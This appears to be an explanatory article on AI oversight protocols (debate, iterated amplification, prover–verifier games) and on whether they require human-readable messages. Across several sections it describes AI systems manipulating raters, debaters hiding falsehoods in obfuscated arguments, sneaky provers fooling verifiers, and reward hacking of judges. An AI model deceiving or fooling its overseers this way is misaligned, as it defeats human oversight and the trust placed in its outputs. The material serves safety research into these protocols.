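# Human-readable language as an unstated requirement of AI oversight protocols

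## What are debate, amplification and prover–verifier training?

Debate, amplification and prover–verifier training are methods for training an AI system on work that its human overseers cannot judge without help. Each is an oversight protocol, a fixed procedure in which a weaker judge, which may be a person or a smaller model, supervises or trains a stronger AI system. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and amplification in 2018, and another OpenAI team adapted prover–verifier games to large language models in 2024.

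Debate, amplification and prover–verifier training address a problem with the training signal, the measure of success from which a machine-learning system learns. A program can compute this signal for the game of Go from the rules, and people can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks "beyond human scale", which a single person can neither perform nor follow well enough to judge. Its examples include making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. The results of such tasks eventually provide a signal, but a system that has to wait several years for economic growth figures learns very slowly. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy, such as how satisfied users report being, and hope that it tracks long-term benefit. A system that optimises such a proxy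 hard enough may learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the same problem as a series of increasingly difficult cases. In easy cases, people can show the system what to do. In harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip, they cannot do the task themselves but can recognise good work. In still harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that objection. The paper arrives at debate by following this sequence of objections and replies to its end.

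### Debate

The simplest version is a game between two AI agents, usually named Alice and Bob, in front of a human judge. It has five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning at the other's expense.

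The judge follows a plainly worded instruction, such as to pick the agent that made the most useful true statement. The agents improve by self-play, playing the game against each other many times, as the strongest Go programs did. Their messages (anything a system sends to the judge) are the answers and the statements, each a sentence of moderate length. If a question comes with more material than a person can take in, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, the agents may also reveal small pieces of it, provided they cannot fake them.

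Irving and colleagues explain the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not considered this, and now favours Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a poor signal to stop, since the judge would have settled on Bali and then on Alaska, each time without knowing the next fact.

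Each agent attacks the point where it thinks the other is weakest, so the debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. Many relevant facts go unmentioned, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. An agent that changes its answer loses. If Alice gave up on Alaska and proposed Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali had been a good enough reply to Alaska. The hope is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree.

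Complexity theory gives a more exact idea of how much debate could extend a judge's reach. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. H can settle problems in the class P alone, by computing H(q). If one agent, Alice, may give it evidence x, it can settle problems in the class NP, which have the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". If a second agent, Bob, may answer x with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice wins if she has a statement x that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both agents play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve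 with a polynomial amount of memory.

Their example is counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states the total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, and Bob picks the part he disputes, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge, which could never have done the full count, only has to do some addition and subtraction and this one test.

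"AI safety via debate" presents this as an analogy. Real judges make mistakes, and the method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may be true in some settings and false in others. The paper also proposes debate as a training method. Once training is over, developers can stop the game after the second step and use the answer.

### Amplification

Iterated amplification, or amplification for short, starts from the observation that a person with several capable assistants can answer harder questions than any of them could alone. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model being trained, and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. H receives a question, Q, and writes a subquestion that would help answer it. X replies with a subanswer. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H uses the subanswers to write an answer, A.

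Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H might ask X to compare how useful the designs are, then their total cost, then their risks. Each subquestion splits further. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of passengers a design serves well and on how much traffic it can carry, while cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To combine the subanswers, H must make value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. The standard for a good answer exists only in how H combines them, and the hope is that X will learn it along with the facts.

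X then learns to predict, directly from Q, the answer that H and X produced together. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines this variant as repeatedly training the model to imitate a human who has access to the model. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to copy the human's part of the work. H′ asks subquestions, combines subanswers, and generates the question–answer pairs from which X learns.

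At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help the human. The human can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. The human can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easier ones for X, and X learns those answers too. At every stage the human and X together should do a little better than X alone, so X always has something to learn. This works even if the collaboration is inefficient. If ten copies of X working together do ten per cent better than one copy, X can still learn from the improvement.

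Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. In one, X had to say where an element ends up after a shuffle σ of up to 64 elements is applied a given number of times. To find where 2k shuffles take x, the algorithm asks X where k shuffles take it, then where another k shuffles take the result, since σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). X learned the five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples. They state clearly that these results don't show whether people can break down messy real-world questions.

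The messages in amplification are the subquestions H sends and the subanswers H receives. H is a judge only in a loose sense, because H composes an answer rather than picking a winner. That answer is the training target, so H has to understand the subanswers well enough to build on them.

### Prover–verifier training

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A language model, the prover, writes a solution to a mathematics problem, ending in a final answer. A smaller model, the verifier, reads the problem and the solution and scores how likely the answer is to be correct. The verifier is the judge here, the written solution is the message, and the prover gets no chance to reply.

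One language model plays two prover roles, and its prompt decides which. As the helpful prover it earns reward for solutions that are correct and that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier all the same. Training alternates between the two sides:

- The verifier trains first. It sees solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, together with the truth about which are correct, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
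- The prover then trains by reinforcement learning, in both roles, against that round's verifier.
- In the next round a fresh verifier learns from a mixture that includes the newest attempts to fool its predecessor.

Kirchner and colleagues aim for checkability, which they define by two conditions. Completeness requires that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and that the verifier accepts them. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model family. They prove that in an idealised game, where the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond as well as possible, an equilibrium exists exactly when both conditions can hold. Neural networks only approximate this ideal. As they ran it, the method also needs an answer key during training, which debate and amplification aim to do without.

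### Internal reasoning and messages

None of these rules refers to the inner workings of the trained system. Irving and colleagues stress that debate "does not restrict the structure of the agents". They compare it with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. AlphaZero's training searches the tree of possible Go games, but the structure of its neural network is unrelated to that tree. They want this freedom because a safe method that produced weaker systems would struggle to compete with unsafe alternatives. Christiano and colleagues similarly say that amplification discards the human's decomposition of the problem after training, and that the finished model may solve the whole problem in a quite different way. Kirchner and colleagues aim for legibility, meaning how easily a judge can tell whether an output is correct by reading it, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

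The claim is correct about architecture, because the judge reads messages and never looks at activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while processing an input. But the messages must still take a form that the judge can assess, whatever the network's design.

A system's internal reasoning and the messages it sends to the judge are easy to confuse, partly because current language models produce both as text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate experiment at Google DeepMind that keeps the two separate. The researchers trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. Each player first writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought that neither the opponent nor the judge can see, and then writes a visible response. A weaker model judges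 the visible text eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. A post of the same title by Brown-Cohen and Kenton adds that a word limit applies to Bob's visible response but not to his private reasoning.

The private text in this experiment is in words, but the judge would receive the same transcript if it were not. Debate, amplification and prover–verifier training directly need only the messages, so a system whose reasoning nobody can read could take part in any of them, as long as it could send messages that the judge can assess. A clear message also need not describe how the system reached its answer. A prover can find a result in one way and justify it in another, and the verifier has no reason to reject the justification if it is sound.

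### The state of the work in 2026

Debate is the most actively researched of the three. Kenton and colleagues found that training with a critic largely stopped the solver from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. It also raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. They had to cap the critic's length, and they tested only mathematics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debaters that had no debate training. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate, while most of the AI judges made no comparable gain.

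Nobody seems to have published a 2026 training run of amplification in its original form. The closest work, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), reverses the roles by having a model split up each task, suggest answers where it is confident and leave the rest to people. This was slightly more accurate than unaided people overall (64.5% against 62.5%), but much less accurate on items the model got wrong when working alone (21.8% against 36.2%). *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to delegate subtasks to copies of itself, but on tasks whose final outcome a program can verify, so it avoids the problem that amplification was meant to solve.

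Work on prover–verifier training continues on a small scale. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train one model, the solver, purely to get the right answer and another, the translator, to rewrite its solution for the verifier. The translator kept the solver's final answer on 99.8% of test problems. They did not measure whether it preserved the solver's reasoning, or whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

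## What must a model be able to say for these protocols to work?

"AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) describes natural-language debate, in which a person judges a dialogue between two agents, as its "eventual goal". Dialogue systems were far too weak for that in 2018, so the paper illustrates the idea with moves in Go and tests it with pixels from an image. Its formal description of the game does not specify what form the messages take.

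Later theory is even more abstract. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a debater as a function from bit strings to bit strings, so any string can be a message. It models human judgment as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question correctly in one step. A real person can fill that role only for questions they understand, so the oracle assumption implicitly requires readable messages.

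### How the assumption came up

The plainest early statement of the assumption is a comment under a 2019 online post, *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. The post discusses safety methods, such as debate and amplification, that adapt existing machine learning instead of waiting for a deeper theory of intelligence. It predicts that the strongest systems will come from whatever training objectives and data work best, perhaps a large collection of video games. A developer could therefore either train a system from scratch to win debates, which would probably produce a weak system, or retrain the strongest available system to debate, at the risk that it already had goals of its own and would hide them.

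One commenter, apparently Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that with amplification or debate "the bet that you're making is that language modeling alone is sufficient". The commenter thought this was probably true, but that people seldom made the assumption explicit and probably should. The assumption holds only if language contains enough structure to teach a system all the high-level thinking that people want from it, and if developers can do without whatever language can't teach, such as fine-grained physical control. The commenter found this plausible if the main job of the first very advanced system is to help build the next one.

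Another commenter doubted that a system would be competitive if it learned only by predicting text or imitating people, and didn't see why debate or amplification had to depend on the bet. The commenter argued that if developers can train a language model jointly on whatever other objectives they need, they could do the same with a different kind of model. The discussion then turned to whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could also have learned to answer questions.

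The two commenters were partly talking about different things. The bet is about where a system gets its abilities. The protocols need something narrower, a language channel (the ability to send the judge messages in a human language) or some substitute that the judge can assess. A system might have such a channel even if it learned most of what it knows from images and games. The reply therefore gives good reason to think language need not be the main training data, but it doesn't remove the need for a channel.

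Hubinger wrote the assumption into a proposal of his own a few weeks later. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) defines its questions and answers as being in natural language, and part of its training signal is the distance between two answers under "some natural language distance metric". In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, he assesses each method's competitiveness by asking whether a team with a reasonable lead could train a system this way without losing that lead, and whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

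Hubinger considers language directly when he discusses amplification. He thinks that imitating human language, with embedded images and video, will probably be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. On that view, amplification is competitive as long as the economically important uses are cognitive. When he discusses debate, he covers the success of self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, the burden of keeping a human in the loop, and a theorem about what arbitrarily strong debaters could prove to a judge, but not whether debaters need language. Yet debate relies heavily on language. Richard Ngo sorted the same proposals along six axes, including how "language-based" they are, and put debate at the high end of that axis, together with amplification as people would run it in practice.

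By 2025 there was less reason to discuss whether a model could use human language. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline the argument a company might one day make that an AI research agent, trained by debate, will not sabotage its work. The agent would start as a pre-trained model, such as one that has learned to predict text. Their key assumptions are that the debaters don't hold back good strategies during training, that the rules stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find, and that human judgments are reliable enough. They don't list the ability to use human language, which a model that writes fluent English already has.

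### Five conditions

Fluent English is neither quite what the protocols need nor all that they need. The requirement has five parts:

1. The messages can express the facts on which the answer depends.
2. The judge can understand the messages.
3. When a message is false, someone can narrow the dispute to a point that the judge can settle.
4. The messages draw on what the system knows.
5. Learning to send them does not cost the system too much ability.

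None of these mentions words. The prime-counting debate meets the first three with nothing but numbers and choices between ranges.

The relevant facts can be hard to express. Suppose the question is about the average of a large data set. The natural debate splits the data into smaller and smaller subsets until the two sides disagree about a single item. Irving and colleagues point out that this requires a way of specifying subsets that the human understands. A range of whole numbers is easy to specify, but a subset of ten million photographs may not be. Some facts also need evidence that the agents can't fake. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails isn't useful if the coin is never revealed.

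Narrowing the dispute lets a judge decide about something too large to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long and complicated change to software. One debater has written the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, where the function calls a library, and claims that the library behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for another version. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

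The messages also have to carry knowledge that the judge lacks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, on problems in code and logic. Debate scored roughly 14 to 16 percentage points higher in three pairings of models and made almost no difference in two, as measured by macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each class of answer equal weight. In all five pairings, the debating model was better at verifying answers than at producing them, so that advantage can't explain the difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether an answer was right, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of trusting it. A critic that writes perfect English adds very little if it can't tell what is true any better than the judge can.

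A system can also know something without being able to argue for it. A doctor who has seen thousands of cases may be right to trust a diagnosis, yet have no chain of reasons that a layperson could check. Debate is much better suited to knowledge that comes from reasoning in steps than from recognising patterns in experience.

The last condition, that the protocol not demand too much extra capacity, determines whether anyone would use it. Irving and colleagues concede that playing the debate game may take more capacity than knowing the answer, in which case systems trained by debate would be weaker than their rivals. They offer three reasons for hope. Other training methods also need extra networks that nobody uses afterwards, arguing against one's own position is a good way to think, and an answer that a system can't explain may be too dangerous to use anyway. The third is a reason to accept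 weaker systems, and it will persuade only developers who are willing to wait.

The PSPACE theorem shows what debate can do in theory with two perfect players, but it does not show whether training would ever produce such players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any research into scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on work that is too hard for their supervisors.

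The three protocols lean on these conditions in different ways:

| Condition | Debate | Amplification | Prover–verifier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express the relevant facts | In claims, objections and revealed evidence | In subquestions from the human and subanswers from the model | In one written solution |
| Judge understands | The disputed point, and how it bears on the answer | Every subanswer, since the human builds on it | Enough of the solution to score it |
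| Narrow a false message | Essential; the opponent does it | The human does it by asking further subquestions | No exchange, so the verifier must spot the flaw unaided |
| Draw on what the system knows | Both sides need to know where an argument is weak | The model must know the answers to the human's subquestions | The solution must support the answer, but need not show how the prover found it |
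| Keep the cost low | Arguing may take capacity away from answering | The model must learn to answer without the human's steps | Solutions that are easier to check may be less accurate |

The human has a harder job in amplification than in debate, because the human has to think of the subquestions. In debate, an agent stronger than the judge looks for the weak point. Irving and colleagues therefore expect debate to keep working where no person could think of a subquestion that would expose an error. To make amplification work as well in such cases, they suggest training a model to ask the subquestions and rewarding it for revealing inconsistencies in the answers.

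### Concepts the judge does not have

A judge may be unable to follow a debate even when both debaters write perfect English. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debate has to go on until it reaches a very simple inference.

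That inference might still be full of unfamiliar terms. Suppose both agents accept that the "free functor" from sets to groups is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. But Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge with some mathematical training but no knowledge of this field can see that the denial contradicts what Alice has already accepted, and can rule against her. Alice can't move her objection to another line, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake is.

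A judge can therefore sometimes do without understanding the words, if the inference is formal enough to check by its structure. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they don't claim to know whether people can do this reliably. They also describe a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can keep only three in mind at once. In theory such a judge is good enough, just as a beginner can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the score, but they suspect that real people would make more mistakes.

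This solution is often unavailable outside mathematics. People constantly reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, and a judge who lacks such a concept has no mechanical procedure to use instead. The judge may also be unfamiliar with the method of reasoning. Someone who doesn't understand probability can't properly weigh several pieces of uncertain evidence, however clearly a debater presents each piece. Irving and colleagues think it plausible that more advanced arguments will depend on methods as unfamiliar to people today as probability is to that judge. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible.

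A judge can also understand a message and still not believe it. Both debaters may accept a premise that the judge rejects, and people tend to assess an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. The evidence on human judges is fairly encouraging. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, using ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. They recorded each person's opinion beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from prior knowledge. Judges who began with low confidence gained the most, and judges who were highly confident afterwards were more often right. With AI models as judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvement to a fall in accuracy, so a readable transcript evidently doesn't guarantee that the judge can use it.

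A debater using ordinary language can make a vague statement early on and decide later what it meant, which it couldn't do with a number or a Go move. The version of debate in Hubinger's overview addresses this with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. That copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so it can't tailor its explanation to what came later.

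When a question is too hard for the judge, Irving and colleagues want the debate to end in an admission of ignorance. The judge would reward an agent for showing that the question can't be settled in the time available. The researchers regard that outcome as harmless, but think it would be dangerous for an agent to mislead the judge.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debate can go wrong even when the debaters and the judge understand all the words and ideas used in it. Irving and colleagues came close to this problem in 2018, when they suggested giving each debater access to the other's activations. They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". To win, an opponent who discovers a lie must still show the judge that it is one.

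Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the current form of this problem, the obfuscated argument, in 2020 after experiments with human debaters and judges. In such an argument, a debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims. At least one of them must be false, but neither debater can work out which.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to explain the problem. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice still claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which one, and RSA encryption is secure only because nobody knows a quick way to do that. If he guesses, he will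 probably pick an interval about which Alice is telling the truth. She can then divide that interval in the same way.

The judge understands every sentence in this debate, and the messages can express the relevant fact, since naming one factor would refute Alice's claim. The debate fails only at the narrowing step. In the original prime-counting example, Bob could always name the false half because the theory assumes he has unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack.

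A dishonest debater can do this without cryptography. To defend a false claim F, the debater can choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert both "A" and "A implies F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then defend A with another uncertain statement, B, by asserting "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false. Each repetition adds claims and makes any particular claim less likely to be the false one.

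The judge then sees a long argument in which every step that anyone checks looks fine, while the opponent insists it contains a mistake. A long, correct argument looks the same to the judge when a dishonest opponent attacks it. Amplification has a similar problem. If the human splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, the model's mistakes may combine into a wrong answer, and the human may have to check the entire tree of subquestions to find out.

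One way around this is to give up on narrowing and have the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge, as in a protocol that Brown-Cohen and others proposed in 2024. An honest debater can then always win with a reasonable amount of computation. But in the software example, the debaters would have to document completely how and why every piece of the code works, which loses most of what made debate attractive.

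### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep the narrowing and change who does it. In the original game, Bob chooses which of Alice's claims to attack, so he loses if he can't find the false one. In prover–estimator debate he only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer to a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
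2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the human can judge.

Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses by the same rule if she is wrong. In the last round, the error is the gap between Bob's probability and the human's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the gap between his probability for a claim and the probability implied by those he gives its parts. Alice also gets a small reward at the start for an answer that agrees with Bob's first estimate. Once Bob leaves no errors she can exploit, this reward is all she can earn, and she earns most of it by answering correctly.

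Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither player can find, and Bob wins without finding it.

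The central theorem generalises this. However Alice argues, Bob can find probabilities that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computation than she does. But his computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. Going from two subclaims to four raises that factor from 64 to 4,096, so Alice can use only a few subclaims in each round.

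Bob can also cheat by giving low probabilities to good subclaims. An honest Alice can withstand this only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, suppose the answer to each subclaim differs from the truth with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are arranged.

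The paper's example is a claim that most of the scientific literature supports a certain drug. Two thirds of the studies are favourable. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. A quarter times four is one, so ρ = 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand.

The protocol is better suited to evidence that accumulates from many sources than to a long chain of deductions in which every step is essential. If Alice has a proof of 1,024 steps, she must split it in half ten times to reach a single step. Both halves must be correct each time, so ρ = 2 at every split. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of splits, which here is 1/2,048. Bob's errors must be smaller than that for the reward to be meaningful, and his computation grows with the square of the precision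 he needs. ρ must be much smaller than the number of subclaims in a round for the protocol to save much work over checking the whole argument.

When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's case, even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but Bob can defeat false arguments without it. Buhl and colleagues make the same point about their safety case, and add that a protocol would not be much use if it left a large share of the questions people care about unanswered. The theory is also still changing. The first version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others. Three of the paper's authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the probability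 of each subclaim taken separately.

The theorem also assumes that a single strategy available to Alice can answer every subclaim that might come up, down to the simplest. A system that recognises the right answer but can't answer the questions it depends on doesn't meet this assumption, however well it uses language.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, and it depends on Alice choosing her strategy first and Bob responding to it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a new protocol with worst-case guarantees, in which a player has a best strategy regardless of what the opponent does.

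In prover–estimator debate, the estimator, Bob, never has to put an objection into words, because his messages to the judge are all probabilities. The prover, Alice, still needs a way to state her subclaims, and Bob has to understand them well enough to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The human has to understand only the last subclaim.

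## Does a model that can write keep its arguments readable under training?

Today's models write fluent English before anyone trains them with an oversight protocol, so a judge can read their arguments at first. Further training can make those arguments unreadable. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and not on the steps that lead to it, a model that once explained itself clearly may stop doing so.

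### Training for correct answers alone

Kirchner and colleagues measured this effect before they tried to prevent it. They took a model from the GPT-4 family, tuned it lightly on mathematics that included human-written derivations, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems. A program rewarded the model only when its final answer matched the answer key. Accuracy rose well above its starting level. The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

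Human contractors then judged samples of the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions by the original model, but were slower and less accurate with the trained one. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a judge is most needed.

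Larger models show some signs of the same pattern. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 openly available models that write out their reasoning. They gave a small model longer and longer opening portions of a larmodel's reasoning and asked it to finish the problem each time. Reasoning scored well if the small model often reached the right answer. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this score, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, came first, and the correlation between accuracy and score was a modest −0.39. The models also differ in many other ways, and the readers were small models rather than people, so Kirchner's before-and-after comparison is better evidence.

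Roytburg and colleagues also scored the reasoning with three reward models, which developers use to grade a model's output during training. Among correct solutions, the scores were almost unrelated to how useful the reasoning was to a weaker reader. Ordinary training with such reward models is therefore unlikely to keep reasoning legible.

### Completeness, soundness and the two rewards

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is to reward the prover for convincing a small verifier, and to train the verifier to resist being fooled. Write x for a problem and z for a solution. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z matches the answer key, and 0 if it does not. The prover π turns a problem into a solution, π(x), and the verifier gives each solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. In this notation, the two conditions for checkability are:

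- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same model family, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

If h(x) is the helpful prover's solution and s(x) the sneaky prover's, the verifier's reward is

Rᵥ = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

Here E is the average over problems, and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the score equals the truth. The verifier earns most by scoring both provers' solutions correctly. The prover's reward is

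Rₚ = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

The second input to r is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role, meaning a right answer from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover. The function r must give any solution that suits the role more reward than any that doesn't, whatever score the verifier gives it. Among solutions that suit the role, r must give more reward to those the verifier scores higher. The sneaky prover therefore gains nothing by arguing persuasively for the right answer.

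These definitions depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty steps counts as correct. A verifier that can solve the problem alone could also satisfy both conditions by comparing the prover's answer with its own, and the prover would then not need to write an argument. The definitions push the prover to explain its answer only if the verifier is too weak to check the answer without an explanation.

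### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues' theorem ties completeness and soundness to a Stackelberg equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game in which one side, here the verifier, commits to a strategy first. For soundness, suppose the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover would earn more by switching to that solution, and the verifier would then lose reward for scoring it too high, so the players were not at an equilibrium.

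Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that the order of play is essential in the original game, where a single prover always argues for "yes", whether or not "yes" is true. They compared eight versions that differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the problem. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If the verifier chooses after learning the problem, it can give the right answer and ignore the prover. If both choose at once, before learning the problem, they can get stuck in a state where the verifier ignores the prover and neither gains by changing strategy alone. Every equilibrium gives a complete and sound protocol only when the verifier commits first, before it knows the problem.

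The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues say they have no such guarantee for neural networks. It also assumes that the prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions, whereas a language model can represent only some of these functions and picks its words partly at random. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that such assumptions can matter. When they relaxed the restrictions on the players' strategies in the theorem for Anil's game, they found a problem that has a valid proof system, but for which reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

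The mathematics also assumes that a good enough verifier exists. Anil and colleagues state this at the outset, and Kim and Lee's proof of a similar theorem for their own game assumes a verifier that classifies every solution correctly. Only experiments can show whether a small model can come close to that. The mathematics doesn't restrict the form of a solution either. It would hold even if z were a list of numbers that no person could interpret, so any claim that the training makes text readable to people has to rest on the experiment.

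### Training in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school problems, added 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated, and split them so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Both models started afresh in each round, so only the verifier's training data changed between rounds.

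The reward that worked best departs from the theory and puts being convincing ahead of playing the assigned role. For each problem and role, the prover wrote a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtracted the batch's average score from each solution's score. Any solution no better than average got −1, even if it suited the role. A solution above average earned its adjusted score if it suited the role and lost that amount if it didn't.

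A second reward, which followed the theory more closely by putting the role first, did worse. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. They trained a very small model to tell which prover had written a solution. With the better reward, its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. With the second reward, it could tell the provers apart throughout.

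Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. To check that this wasn't a side effect of one model playing both roles, the researchers also trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. Two of the three kinds of attack still worked until the fourth round against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, after the initial round, no attack worked within 8,000 training steps.

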